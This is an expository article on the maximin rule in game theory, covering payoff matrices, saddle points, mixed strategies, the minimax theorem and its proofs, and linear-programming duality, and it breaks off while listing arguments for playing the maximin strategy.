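# The maximin rule for payoff matrices: security levels, the minimax theorem and where the rule fails

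## Payoff matrices and the row-minimum rule

The maximin rule is a way of choosing an action when the result also depends on something the chooser does not control, most often an opponent's choice. The chooser finds the worst result each action could bring and takes the action whose worst result is best. The rule is part of game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose outcomes depend on several people, and of decision theory, which also covers a single person choosing under uncertainty. Statisticians and engineers use versions of it, often under the name minimax.

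### The matrix and its entries

The simplest setting has two players. The row player has a list of actions and must choose one. The column player has another list and chooses at the same time, without seeing what the row player does. A table with one row for each action of the row player and one column for each action of the column player can then hold every possible result. This is the payoff matrix, and a(i, j) stands for the entry in row i and column j, which is what the row player gets when those two actions meet. UCSB's *Game Theory Lecture #9*, a set of teaching notes from the University of California, Santa Barbara, uses a matrix about as small as an interesting one can be:

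| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Row 2 | 1 | 2 |

Row 1 gives the row player 3 if the column player chooses left and 0 if the column player chooses right.

A game with many moves, such as chess, can also be written as a payoff matrix. Each row is then a complete plan covering every position that might arise, and each player picks one plan before play begins. Luce and Raiffa (1957) use this device in *Games and Decisions*, an early critical survey of the field, to justify studying games in which each side moves only once. Choosing one row outright is a pure strategy. The row player may instead choose at random, for instance by tossing a coin between row 1 and row 2, and a set of probabilities over the rows is a mixed strategy.

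The entries are utilities, numbers that represent the row player's preferences among the outcomes. The maximin choice among pure strategies depends only on the order of the entries, so it stays the same if the 3 in the matrix becomes 30. With mixed strategies, the order is not enough, because the row player must also compare gambles with outcomes. Suppose the column player takes left and the row player tosses the coin, which gives 3 or 1 with equal chances. The toss averages 2, so it is exactly as good as the outcome worth 2. Changing the 3 to 30 or 2.1 leaves the order of the four outcomes the same, but with 30 the toss is far better than the outcome worth 2, and with 2.1 it averages 1.55 and is worse.

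Von Neumann and Morgenstern's *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944) uses a person's choices among gambles to place outcomes on a numerical scale. Suppose someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to milk is offered either a cup of coffee for certain or a glass that a chance device fills with tea or milk. If they prefer the coffee when the chances are even, coffee is nearer to tea than to milk on their scale, and varying the chances until they are indifferent fixes its exact position. If they are indifferent when the chance of tea is two-thirds, coffee has a utility of 2/3 on a scale with milk at 0 and tea at 1. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, so multiplying all the utilities by a positive constant and adding another constant describes the same person equally well. For example, milk, coffee and tea could be 0, 2 and 3. On every such scale, the utility of a gamble is the average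 of its prizes' utilities, weighted by their chances, so a player can use these numbers to evaluate a mixed strategy.

The construction works only for people whose choices are consistent. Between two gambles with the same two prizes, for example, they must prefer the one with the better chance of the better prize. Luce and Raiffa also warn against reading too much into the numbers. Someone who is indifferent between paying $9 for certain and an even chance of paying $10 or nothing has utilities of 1, 1/2 and 0 for losing nothing, $9 and $10. Luce and Raiffa do not conclude that moving from a $10 loss to a $9 loss is as enjoyable as moving from a $9 loss to none, since the numbers reflect an attitude to gambling. Von Neumann and Morgenstern were more willing to treat gambles as evidence of how strong a preference is. The maximin rule does not depend on which view is right.

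### The other player

In a zero-sum game the column player's payoff is the negative of the row player's, so one matrix describes both sides. An entry of 3 means that the row player gets 3 and the column player gets −3. Matching pennies is the standard example. Each player shows heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match and the other wins if they differ. Luce and Raiffa call the players in a zero-sum game strict adversaries. Whenever one prefers outcome x to outcome y, the other prefers y to x, and the same holds for gambles over outcomes.

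That last condition is easy to overlook when the payoffs are money. Suppose that under x the row player pays the column player $2, and that under y the row player pays $500 with probability 1/500 and otherwise nothing. Every dollar one player loses, the other gains. Yet a cautious row player may prefer to pay the $2, and the column player may also prefer a sure $2, in which case both prefer x to y. Real conflicts often leave some room for agreement of this kind. Luce and Raiffa argue that nobody should treat bargaining between labour and management, competition between two sellers or trade between two countries as zero-sum. They doubt that even a war as a whole is zero-sum, since both sides presumably prefer a draw to mutual annihilation. For such games, each cell of the table needs a number for each player.

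A best response is a strategy that earns the most against a given strategy of the opponent. In the two-row matrix, row 1 is the best response to left (3 rather than 1) and row 2 is the best response to right (2 rather than 0), so the row player's best choice depends on the column player's. If the game is zero-sum, trying to predict the column player's choice leads in a circle. The column player's best response to row 1 is right, the row player's best response to right is row 2, the column player's best response to row 2 is left, and the row player's best response to left is row 1.

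### Finding the row minimum

The maximin rule offers a way to choose without first predicting the opponent. With pure strategies it has two steps:

1. In each row, find the lowest entry. This is the row minimum, the amount the action guarantees whatever the opponent does.
2. Choose the row whose row minimum is highest.

In symbols, the row player's guarantee is

v = maxᵢ minⱼ a(i, j).

Row 1 of the matrix above has entries 3 and 0, so its minimum is 0. Row 2 has entries 1 and 2, so its minimum is 1. The row player chooses row 2 because its minimum is larger. That minimum, 1, is the player's pure security level, the highest payoff the player can guarantee by picking a single action. Luce and Raiffa use "security level" for the minimum of each row, while UCSB uses it only for the best guarantee the player can reach.

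As UCSB explains, the formula reads from left to right, so the row player commits to a row first, and the opponent then sees it and picks the column that gives the row player the least. Simultaneous play is more favourable to the row player than this, so v is a guarantee. The row player gets at least 1 from row 2 even if the column player knows the choice beforehand. A player who may randomise can often guarantee a higher expected payoff, called the mixed security level.

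A larger matrix from Luce and Raiffa illustrates the same procedure. The last column gives the sum of each row, which the procedure does not use.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Row minimum | Row total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 18 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 23 |
| Row 2 | 0 | 3 | 8 | 20 | 0 | 31 |
| Row 3 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 19 |
| Row 4 | 16 | 4 | 2 | 25 | 2 | 47 |
| Row 5 | 9 | 3 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 32 |

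Row 3 is the maximin choice because it has the highest minimum, which gives a pure security level of 4, even though its payoffs have the lowest total of the five rows. Row 4 would yield 16 or 25 against two of the columns, but those payoffs don't count under the rule because row 4 could also yield 2.

The rule uses only the row player's own payoffs, so the maximin row is the same whether the game is zero-sum or the two players want the same thing. The rule also ignores probabilities. In the two-row matrix, it would still select row 2 even if the row player were nearly certain that the column player would choose left. Within each row only the lowest entry counts, so raising the 3 to a million would not change the choice. Most of the objections to the rule concern this last feature.

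Rows can tie, as both rows do in matching pennies, where each has a minimum of −1. Two rows can also tie even when one is clearly better. The rows (0, 1) and (0, 0) both have a minimum of 0, yet nobody has a reason to choose the second. Luce and Raiffa fix this by removing any action that is weakly dominated, meaning that some other action is at least as good in every column and better in at least one.

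A payoff matrix can also include hard requirements, such as that a bridge must not collapse in any of the conditions an engineer considers. *Wald's Mighty Maximin*, Sniedovich's tutorial on the rule, enters minus infinity wherever an action breaks a requirement. One such entry makes the row minimum minus infinity, which rules out the action unless every other action also breaks a requirement in some condition. The tutorial also gives an equivalent form of the rule that is convenient for computation, which is to find the largest number v such that some row has no entry below v.

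### Maximin, minimax and losses

Maximin and minimax are often not interchangeable. Maximin takes the minimum of each row and then the largest of those minima. Minimax, applied to the same matrix, takes the maximum of each column and then the smallest of those maxima. In the two-row matrix, the column maxima are 3 for left and 2 for right, so the minimax is 2, while the maximin is 1. Among single columns, the column player's minimax choice is therefore the right-hand column, which limits the row player to at most 2.

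In a zero-sum game, the column player's minimax strategy is also their maximin strategy. Here the column player's worst payoff is −3 from left and −2 from right, so the maximin choice is right. In other games the two strategies can differ, because maximin depends only on the column player's own payoffs and minimax only on the row player's. A column player who uses minimax may therefore give up a good deal to keep the row player's payoff down.

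A second source of confusion is that some fields record losses where game theorists record gains. A loss is a payoff with its sign reversed, so the worst case in a row becomes the highest number in it. LaValle (2020), in *Deterministic Strategies*, finds the maximum cost in each row and selects the row where that maximum is smallest. Written as losses, the two rows of the small matrix become (−3, 0) and (−1, −2). Their maxima are 0 and −1, so the choice is row 2 as before. Minimising the maximum loss is the same as maximising the minimum gain, which is why statisticians usually use "minimax" for the rule that game theorists call maximin. Luce and Raiffa describe a rule that is different despite its name, the "minimax risk" criterion of the statistician Leonard Savage. It minimises the largest gap between what an action pays and the best entry in the same column, a gap now better known as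 regret.

### From games to statistics

The game-theoretic version of the rule goes back to von Neumann's 1928 paper *Zur Theorie der Gesellschaftsspiele* ("On the Theory of Parlour Games"), which contains his minimax theorem for zero-sum games with mixed strategies. Sniedovich traces the older idea of making the worst case as mild as possible to the eighteenth century, when Johann Heinrich Lambert wanted to adjust survey measurements to minimize the largest remaining error but admitted that he had no general method for doing it. Lambert's problem involved neither an opponent nor uncertainty about the state of the world.

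Abraham Wald, a mathematician at Columbia University, applied the idea to decisions under uncertainty. He published an outline in 1939, recognised the link with game theory in 1945, and gave the full theory in *Statistical Decision Functions* (Wald, 1950). In it, an experimenter must make a decision without knowing a fact that determines which decision is right. For example, the experimenter may have to accept or reject a factory lot in which an unknown fraction of the units is defective, and may inspect a sample first if complete inspection costs too much. Wald calls any rule for what to observe and what to decide afterwards a decision function. Its risk in a given true state is the expected loss from wrong decisions plus the expected cost of the observations. The minimax solution is the decision function whose highest risk is lowest.

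An example with invented figures shows the parallel with a payoff matrix. Suppose accepting a bad lot costs 10, rejecting a good one costs 4, and a test costs 1 and gives the wrong answer one time in ten.

| | Lot is good | Lot is bad | Highest risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept without testing | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Reject without testing | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Test, then follow the result | 1.4 | 2 | 2 |

Testing has a risk of 1 + 0.4 if the lot is good and 1 + 1 if it is bad, so its highest risk is 2, and the minimax solution is to test. Real problems have many more columns, because the fraction of defective units can take many values, and usually infinitely many rows. Von Neumann's theory covered only finite lists of actions, so Wald had to extend it.

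In this reading the experimenter is one player and "Nature", who picks the true state of affairs, is the other. Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Statistical game* still defines the subject this way, as a zero-sum game between nature and a statistician in which nature's payoff is the statistician's loss. Wald acknowledged that the comparison is imperfect, because the experimenter wants a low risk but "we can hardly say that Nature wishes to maximize" it. He argued only that, since the experimenter does not know Nature's choice, it is perhaps not unreasonable to act as if Nature were hostile. He recommended the minimax solution for cases in which the experimenter has no known probabilities for the possible states. Luce and Raiffa are more skeptical of treating nature as hostile because nature, unlike an opponent in a zero-sum game, has no motive to choose the column that is worst for the row player.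 They still allow that so conservative a rule may be wise for someone who knows nothing about which state is the true one.

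## Saddle points, mixed strategies and von Neumann's minimax theorem

In the two-row matrix, where row 1 pays 3 or 0 and row 2 pays 1 or 2, the row player can guarantee 1 with a single row, and the column player can hold the row player to 2 with a single column. In no matrix can the guarantee be larger than the cap. Take any row i and any column j, and look at the entry where they cross. It is at least the lowest entry in its row and at most the highest entry in its column:

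minimum of row i ≤ a(i, j) ≤ maximum of column j.

This holds for every pair, so it holds for the row with the best minimum and the column with the smallest maximum:

maxᵢ minⱼ a(i, j) ≤ minⱼ maxᵢ a(i, j).

This is the max-min inequality. The row player commits first on the left side and the column player commits first on the right, so replying is never worse than committing first. In the two-row matrix the two sides differ by 1, which is how much the row player gains from seeing the column player's choice instead of revealing a row first.

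### Saddle points

Sometimes the order makes no difference. Luce and Raiffa's five-row matrix is an example, as the column maxima show.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Row minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 18 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Row 2 | 0 | 3 | 8 | 20 | 0 |
| Row 3 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Row 4 | 16 | 4 | 2 | 25 | 2 |
| Row 5 | 9 | 3 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Column maximum | 18 | 4 | 8 | 25 | |

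Row 3 guarantees the row player at least 4, and column 2 limits that player to at most 4. The entry where they cross is the lowest in its row and the highest in its column. Such an entry is called a saddle point, after the middle of a horse's saddle, which is the lowest point from front to back and the highest from side to side.

Neither player gains by unilaterally leaving a saddle point. If the column player stays with column 2, the row player gets 4 from row 3 and 3, 3, 4 and 3 from the other rows. If the row player stays with row 3, the column player loses 4 with column 2 and 5 with any other column. The pair is therefore a Nash equilibrium, in which each strategy is a best response to the other. Row 4 also gives the row player 4 against column 2, but it is not part of a saddle point, because the column player would switch to column 3 and hold the row player to 2. In *Minimax principle*,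 Yanovskaya states the general result that the two sides of the max-min inequality are equal exactly when some pair of strategies is stable in this way.

A matrix can have several saddle points, but the players don't need to agree on one. Suppose a(i, j) and a(k, l) are both saddle points. Then

a(i, j) ≤ a(i, l) ≤ a(k, l) ≤ a(k, j) ≤ a(i, j),

where each step uses the fact that a saddle point is lowest in its row or highest in its column. The chain ends where it began, so all four entries are equal. If the row player has one saddle point in mind and the column player another, they still end up at a saddle point with the same payoff.

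Every finite zero-sum game in which the players move in turn and see all earlier moves, such as chess, has a saddle point when written as a matrix of complete plans. Working backwards from the final positions gives each player a best move at every point, so neither player needs to keep their plan secret.

The two-row matrix has no saddle point, so its best responses cycle. If both players apply the maximin rule to single actions, they choose row 2 and right, and the column player would then have done better with left. The security level of 1 is still guaranteed, but the rule is unstable because a player who expects the opponent to follow it has a reason to break it.

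### Choosing at random

If the row player chooses row 1 with probability p and row 2 with probability 1 − p, the expected payoff is 3p + (1 − p) = 1 + 2p against left and 2(1 − p) = 2 − 2p against right.

| Probability of row 1 | Against left | Against right | Guaranteed expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1/4 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 1/2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Raising p increases the row player's expected payoff against left and lowers it against right, so the guaranteed payoff is highest where the two are equal, at p = 1/4. The row player then expects 1.5 whatever the column player does, which is 0.5 more than they can guarantee with any single row.

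If the column player chooses left and right with equal chances, row 1 is worth 1.5 and row 2 is worth (1 + 2)/2, which is also 1.5. No strategy of the row player can then earn more than 1.5 on average, so 1.5 is the most the row player can guarantee. Without randomising, the row player could guarantee only 1, and the column player could only hold the row player to 2.

Mixing works because row 1 is weak against right and row 2 is weak against left, and the column player has to pick one column to use against both. The improvement depends on the column player not seeing the result of the draw. Otherwise, the column player would answer row 1 with right and row 2 with left, and the mix would earn only 1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1 = 0.75, less than row 2 earns alone. Knowing only that p is 1/4 would not help the column player.

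The mix guarantees only an expected payoff. Against right, the row player gets 0 a quarter of the time, although row 2 alone always gives at least 1. The rule now takes the worst case over the opponent's actions and an average over the player's own randomization. That average is the correct measure when the entries are utilities, but a cautious player whose entries are in money would have to convert them to utilities first. Repetition makes the average easier to rely on. Over 100 rounds with a fresh draw each time, the row player's average payoff would usually fall between about 1.33 and 1.67.

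### The theorem and a proof

In 1928 von Neumann proved that mixing closes the gap in every finite matrix. Let p₁, …, pₘ be the row player's probabilities for the m rows and q₁, …, qₙ the column player's for the n columns. The expected payoff is

E(p, q) = Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢ a(i, j) qⱼ.

The minimax theorem is that, for every matrix of real numbers with finitely many rows and columns,

max over p of min over q of E(p, q) = min over q of max over p of E(p, q).

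The number on both sides is the value of the game, which equals the row player's mixed security level. A mix p that reaches the maximum on the left is a maximin strategy for the row player, and a mix q that reaches the minimum on the right is a minimax strategy for the column player. The column player doesn't need to randomise against a known p, because an average of column payoffs cannot be lower than the lowest of them, so it is enough to check a mix against single columns, as in the table above.

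The minimax theorem has several quite different proofs. One of the clearest is geometrical and uses a result that the French mathematician Jean Ville published in 1938. For any target t, either the column player has a mix against which every row earns t or less, or the row player has a mix that earns more than t against every column.

1. Subtract t from every entry. All expected payoffs fall by t, so the target becomes 0.
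2. Draw each column as a point, with one coordinate for each row. In a matrix with two rows the points lie in a plane. By mixing columns, the column player can reach any point of the convex shape C that has these points as its corners. The coordinates of the chosen point are the expected payoffs of the rows.
3. Let N be the set of points with no positive coordinate. If C and N have a point in common, the corresponding mix holds every row to 0 or less, and the column player has succeeded.
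4. If they have no point in common, a flat boundary fits strictly between them, because both sets are convex and closed and C is bounded. In two dimensions the boundary is a line, and in general it is called a separating hyperplane. In symbols, there are weights w₁, …, wₘ and a number c such that the weighted sum of coordinates is above c everywhere in C and below c everywhere in N. The origin is in N and has a weighted sum of 0, so c is positive.
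5. No weight can be negative. If w₁ were, a point of N with a hugely negative first coordinate and zeros elsewhere would have a hugely positive weighted sum, which step 4 rules out. The weights cannot all be zero either, since the sum is positive on C.
6. Divide the weights by their total so that they add up to 1. They are now a mixed strategy for the row player. Every column is a point of C, so this mix earns more than 0 against every column.

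The minimax theorem now follows. Let u be the most the row player can guarantee with a mix, and let v be the lowest expected payoff to which the column player can hold the row player with a mix. The max-min inequality also applies to mixes, so u ≤ v. Suppose u < v, and choose t strictly between them. The column player cannot hold every row to t, so by Ville's result the row player can guarantee more than t. This contradicts the definition of u, since t > u. So u = v.

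In the two-row matrix the columns are the points (3, 1) and (0, 2), and C is the line segment between them. Before the subtraction in step 1, N is the region below and to the left of the point (t, t). As t rises from 1, the corner of that region moves up the diagonal until it meets the segment at (1.5, 1.5). The segment lies on the line where one quarter of the first coordinate plus three quarters of the second equals 1.5, and these weights are the row player's optimal mix. The corner meets the segment at its midpoint, so the column player's optimal mix gives each column a weight of one half.

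Émile Borel described mixed strategies before von Neumann, in a series of notes in the 1920s. He solved some small symmetric games but at first doubted that larger ones would always have such solutions. Von Neumann later said he had thought there was nothing worth publishing until he had the minimax theorem. His 1928 proof was long and did not use the geometry above. The historian Tinne Hoff Kjeldsen's *John von Neumann's Conception of the Minimax Theorem* (2001) argues against the view that he saw all of the theorem's mathematical connections from the start. In her account, he first treated it as part of the study of games, then connected it to fixed-point theory in the 1930s through his work on a growing economy, and connected it to the theory of convex sets and linear inequalities only in the 1944 book with Morgenstern.

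### Which actions an optimal mix uses

An optimal mix often leaves some actions out. Suppose both players use optimal mixes and the value of the game is v. Against the column player's mix, every row has an expected payoff of at most v, and the row player's mix averages exactly v. An average of numbers that are all at most v can equal v only if every number with positive weight equals v. So each row in use earns exactly v, and any row that earns less has probability zero. Similarly, against the row player's mix, each column in use gives the row player exactly v, and any column that gives more has probability zero. These are the support conditions, where the support of a mix is the set of actions with positive probability.

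Lynn Loomis published a proof in 1946 that rests on a similar observation. Von Stengel (2022), in *Zero-Sum Games and Linear Programming Duality*, thinks it should be the standard textbook proof. It works by induction on the size of the matrix. The column player's best mix holds every row to at most v, the lowest level attainable. If one row earns less than v against this mix, the game without that row has a value by the induction hypothesis. That value cannot exceed v, because the row player has lost an option. It also cannot be below v, because the column player could then shift slightly towards the best mix for the smaller game and hold every row, including the deleted one, below v. The value of the smaller game is therefore v, and the row player can guarantee v in the full game by not using the deleted row. If no row earns less than v and no column gives the row player more than their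 guarantee, then v already equals that guarantee.

The mix with p = 1/4 in the two-row matrix is an equaliser strategy, which means that it earns the same expected payoff against every action of the opponent. In a game with two rows and two columns and no saddle point, both optimal mixes are equalisers, so there is a formula for them. With payoffs a and b in the first row and c and d in the second,

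p = (d − c)/(a − b − c + d), and v = (ad − bc)/(a − b − c + d).

For the running example this gives p = (2 − 1)/4 = 1/4 and v = (6 − 0)/4 = 1.5. If each player has an equaliser, both are optimal, because the payoff when they meet is both the row player's guarantee and the column player's cap. One equaliser alone does not establish optimality. For example, a row that gives 0 in every column is an equaliser, but a row that gives 1 in every column is better. An optimal strategy also need not be an equaliser. Row 3 of the five-row matrix is optimal, but its payoffs are 5, 4, 5 and 5.

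By the support conditions, row 1, row 2 and every mixture of them earn 1.5 against the column player's half-and-half mix, so the row player gains nothing in that case by choosing row 1 exactly a quarter of the time. The reason to do so is that other mixes would let the column player do better by changing columns. The theorem does not settle whether that reason is sufficient when the column player might not change, which is a question for the argument behind the maximin rule.

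Optimal mixes need not be unique. Von Stengel gives this game with value 1:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Row 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

The row player has to toss a fair coin, because any other mix earns less than 1 against middle or right. The column player doesn't have to randomise and can choose left every time, toss a fair coin between middle and right, or mix these two plans in any proportion.

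### Finding the mix by linear programming

For larger matrices the search for the best mix is a linear program, a problem in which a linear quantity is to be as large or as small as possible subject to linear equations and inequalities. The row player's program has the probabilities and the guarantee u as its unknowns:

- maximise u
- subject to p₁a(1, j) + … + pₘa(m, j) ≥ u for every column j,
- with p₁ + … + pₘ = 1 and no pᵢ negative.

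If the row player must choose a single row, so that one probability is 1, the problem reduces to Sniedovich's form of the rule, which is to find the largest number that some row's payoffs never fall below. The column player minimises v subject to a(i, 1)q₁ + … + a(i, n)qₙ ≤ v for every row i, where the q's are also probabilities.

These two programs are duals of each other. Every linear program has a dual, built from the same numbers with the roles of variables and constraints exchanged. By the duality theorem, if both programs have solutions that satisfy their constraints, their best values are equal. Both do here, since any probabilities satisfy the constraints if u is low enough and v is high enough. So u = v at the optimum, which gives another proof of the minimax theorem, a short one given the duality theorem.

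Suppose two commanders each divide eight units between two battlefields, and the column player has four extra units already in place on the second. The row player scores 1 for having more units on either battlefield (winning both is impossible), −1 for having fewer on both, and 0 for a tie on one and a loss on the other. Each commander can send zero to eight units to the first battlefield, so the full matrix is nine by nine. Aspect and Ewerhart (2026), in *Finite Approximations of the Sion–Wolfe Game*, proved that only three actions on each side matter to the optimal mixes. The labels below are the numbers of units sent to the first battlefield.

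| | Column player sends 3 | Sends 4 | Sends 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row player sends 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Sends 3 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Sends 8 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In this smaller matrix the row minima are −1, −1 and 0 and the column maxima are all 1, so single actions leave the payoff anywhere between 0 and 1. The row player's program is to maximise u subject to

- −p₁ + p₃ ≥ u,
- −p₂ + p₃ ≥ u,
- p₁ + p₂ ≥ u,

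where the probabilities add up to 1. Try the case in which all three inequalities are equalities. The top two give p₁ = p₂ = p₃ − u. The last gives p₁ + p₂ = u, so p₁ and p₂ are each u/2 and p₃ is 3u/2. The total is 5u/2, which must be 1, so u = 2/5 and the mix is (1/5, 1/5, 3/5).

Solving the column player's program confirms the guess about which inequalities are tight. The reduced matrix is symmetric about its diagonal, so the same probabilities, 1/5, 1/5 and 3/5, make every row worth 2/5. The row player can guarantee 2/5 and the column player can hold the row player to 2/5, so both mixes are optimal. The support conditions explain why the other rows of the full matrix drop out. For instance, sending one unit earns −1 against 3, −1 against 4 and 1 against 8, so its expected payoff against the column player's mix is 1/5, less than the value.

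An older form of the program is convenient for solving by hand. If some entries are not positive, adding a large enough constant to every entry makes them so. This raises the value by that constant and leaves the optimal mixes unchanged. The program then maximises the sum of nonnegative numbers x₁, …, xₙ, subject to each row's total of a(i, j)xⱼ being at most 1. The value is 1 divided by the largest sum, and multiplying the x's by the value gives the column player's probabilities. The two-row matrix needs no added constant because its value is already positive. Its constraints are 3x₁ ≤ 1 and x₁ + 2x₂ ≤ 1. The best choice is x₁ = x₂ = 1/3, with a sum of 2/3, so the value is 3/2 and the column player's mix is half and half.

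### Turning a linear program into a game

In October 1947 George Dantzig, who was developing linear programming, visited von Neumann to explain his ideas, and von Neumann gave him a lecture on duality. Von Neumann had guessed that duality and his minimax theorem were equivalent. Deriving the theorem from duality is easy, as shown above, but a correct proof in the other direction took much longer to find.

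In 1951 Dantzig published a way to turn any linear program into a zero-sum game with one action for each constraint, one for each variable, and one extra. Swapping the players' roles leaves the game unchanged, as in rock-paper-scissors, so its value is 0. If an optimal mix gives the extra action a positive probability t, dividing the other probabilities by t yields optimal solutions to the program and its dual. If every optimal mix gives the extra action probability 0 and has a positive expected payoff against it, at least one of the two programs has no solution that satisfies its constraints.

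The difficulty is a mix that leaves the extra action out and earns exactly 0 against it. A tiny program that von Stengel uses for a related point is enough to produce one: maximise x₂ subject to x₂ ≤ 1, with another nonnegative variable x₁ that has no effect on anything. The obvious answer is 1. Dantzig's game for it, with y as the action for the constraint and t as the extra action, is:

| | y | x₁ | x₂ | t |
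|---|---|---|---|---|
| y | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| x₁ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x₂ | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| t | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

This game is rock-paper-scissors with a fourth action, x₁, that always ties. Playing y, x₂ and t with probability 1/3 each is optimal, and dividing x₂ by t gives the correct value, x₂ = 1. Always playing x₁ is also optimal, but then t = 0, so we can't divide by t and the solution gives no information about the program.

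Dantzig knew about the gap. Luce and Raiffa asserted without proof a fact that would have closed it, roughly that if the extra action ties in every optimal mix, some optimal mix must use it. Von Stengel shows that assuming this fact is enough to prove duality directly, without the game. Ilan Adler repaired the argument in 2013. When the game gives an uninformative answer, his method eliminates the variables that appear in that answer and solves a new game, repeating this at most as many times as there are variables. He also gave a version that needs only one game, for programs whose numbers are of a kind, such as whole numbers, that allows a bound on the size of the solutions. In 2023, Benjamin Brooks and Philip Reny constructed another single game, whose solution gives either the optimum or a proof that there is none.

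Von Stengel's repair, the easiest to follow, adds one row to Dantzig's matrix. The row has 1 in every column except t, where it has −M for a large number M (in the example, M = 3 is enough). A column player who always chooses x₁ now loses 1 to the new row. To keep the loss at 0, the player must choose t at least a quarter of the time. This removes the uninformative solution, but the mix of y, x₂ and t still works.

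A method for solving matrix games is also a method for solving linear programs, and every difficulty in computing one applies to the other. The main difficulty was the number of steps. Leonid Khachiyan showed in 1979 that a computer can solve any linear program in a number of steps that is at most a polynomial in the size of the problem, but "size" includes the number of digits in the data, as Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*. With longer numbers, each multiplication takes longer, and the method may also need more of them. For a game, that meant a ten-by-ten matrix with thousand-digit payoffs could need far more arithmetic operations than one with single-digit payoffs.

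A strongly polynomial algorithm avoids this. The number of arithmetic operations it performs is bounded by a polynomial in how many numbers the input contains, and the numbers it works with along the way must not become excessively long. As late as October 2026, *Solving Classes of Linear Programs with Strongly Polynomial Straight Line Complexity* (2026) listed the existence of such an algorithm for all linear programs as an open question. OpenAI published one on 24 November (Kalai 2026, *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*).

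The result applies directly to matrix games, because the row player's problem is a linear program with one more variable than there are rows. The number of operations needed to find the value and an optimal mix now has a bound that depends only on the numbers of rows and columns. Solving games first would not have been easier, because Adler's reduction is strongly polynomial and would have turned a strongly polynomial algorithm for games into one for all linear programs.

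The result matters more for theory than for solving payoff matrices in practice. Most software for linear programs has long relied in part on Dantzig's simplex method, which moves from corner to corner of the set of allowed solutions. Another OpenAI proof of the same day implies that the textbook version of that method cannot always finish in polynomial time, because some sets have corners too many moves apart. But Huiberts puts the smallest set in that construction at 10 to the power 10¹⁹ dimensions, and working software does not follow the textbook version.

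A polynomial bound is also less useful when the matrix itself is enormous. If a game has 30 positions at which the row player picks one of two moves, the matrix has 2³⁰ rows, more than a billion, even if the player must always make the same move at the same position. Lu, Xiao and Fang (2026), in *A Polynomial Algorithm for Stochastic Mean-Payoff Games*, work with the positions directly, without writing out the matrix. They use part of OpenAI's method to solve zero-sum games that two players and chance play on a network, where both players see every move and the payoff is a long-run average. Their bound doesn't depend on the size of the payoffs or on the probabilities, but it grows very fast with the number of positions at which chance moves, so the method is polynomial only if that number is fixed.

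### Games with infinitely many actions

The minimax theorem needs finitely many rows and columns. Suppose that two players each name a whole number and the higher one wins 1 from the other. Whatever mix the row player chooses, the column player can name a number so large that the mix almost never reaches it. The row player therefore can't guarantee anything better than a near-certain loss, and by symmetry neither can the column player. Even with mixed strategies, the row player's maximin payoff is −1 and the minimax payoff is 1.

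That example depends on unbounded numbers, but Ville had one in which the players choose from a bounded interval. Dresher and McKinsey examined it for the RAND Corporation in *Ville's Example of a Game Without a Strategic Saddle-Point* (1948). The best-known case, published by Maurice Sion and Philip Wolfe in 1957, is the battlefield game with armies that can be divided as finely as the commanders like. Each player has an army of size 1, and the column player has an extra half on the second battlefield. The most the row player can guarantee is 1/3, for instance by sending nothing, half or everything to the first battlefield with equal chances. The column player can hold the row player to 3/7 and no lower, by sending a quarter with probability 1/7, half with probability 2/7 and everything with probability 4/7. Because these two bounds differ, the game has no single value.

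The trouble comes from jumps in the payoff at ties. If the column player sends everything to the first battlefield, a row player who sends slightly less than half there keeps enough back to win the second, while one who sends exactly half only ties on the second. The row player therefore wants to send as close to half as possible without reaching it, but no number below half is the closest. With eight indivisible units, the closest is three.

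Finite games with armies of more and more units approach the infinite game, but their values have different limits depending on how the games are set up, so there is no clear reason to choose one limit as the infinite game's value. Aspect and Ewerhart found that with an even number of units, from four upwards, the value is always 2/5, inside the gap. With an odd number, from five upwards, it is 3/7, the upper end of the gap. An odd number also makes ties on the second battlefield impossible, because the extra half-army is not a whole number of units. When they adjusted the payoffs to bring those ties back, the value became 2/5, 1/3 or 1/2 depending on whom the adjustment favoured, and 1/2 is outside the gap.

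Infinite games have values under suitable conditions. Ville proved the minimax theorem for games in which each player chooses a number between 0 and 1 and the payoff is continuous, meaning that a small change in either number changes the payoff only slightly. Continuity is not necessary for a game to have a value. If every tie in the Sion and Wolfe game counts as a win for the row player, or every tie counts as a win for the column player, the payoff still jumps but the game has a value.

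## Arguments for playing the maximin strategy against an opponent with opposed interests

The minimax theorem establishes how much the row player can guarantee in a finite zero-sum game. It does not establish that a sensible player should settle for that amount, and neither do the axioms of utility. Those axioms cover choices between gambles with known probabilities, and the row player is not given the probabilities of the opponent's actions. Hart, Modica and Schmeidler (1994) point out in *A Neo2Bayesian Foundation of the Maxmin Value for Two-Person Zero-Sum Games* that von Neumann and Morgenstern's claim that the good way to play is to choose a strategy that secures the value does not follow from their axioms.

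There are three main arguments for playing the maximin strategy. One rests on the payoff it guarantees, one on the danger that the opponent will predict the row player's strategy, and one on the opponent's best play. The two-row matrix is a convenient test for all three. Row 1 pays 3 against left and 0 against right, while row 2 pays 1 against left and 2 against right. The value is 1.5, and the maximin strategy is to play row 1 a quarter of the time.

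### The guarantee

The simplest argument has three premises.

1. The maximin strategy earns at least the value, in expectation, whatever the opponent does.
2. No other strategy guarantees more than the value.
3. A player should choose a strategy with the highest guarantee.

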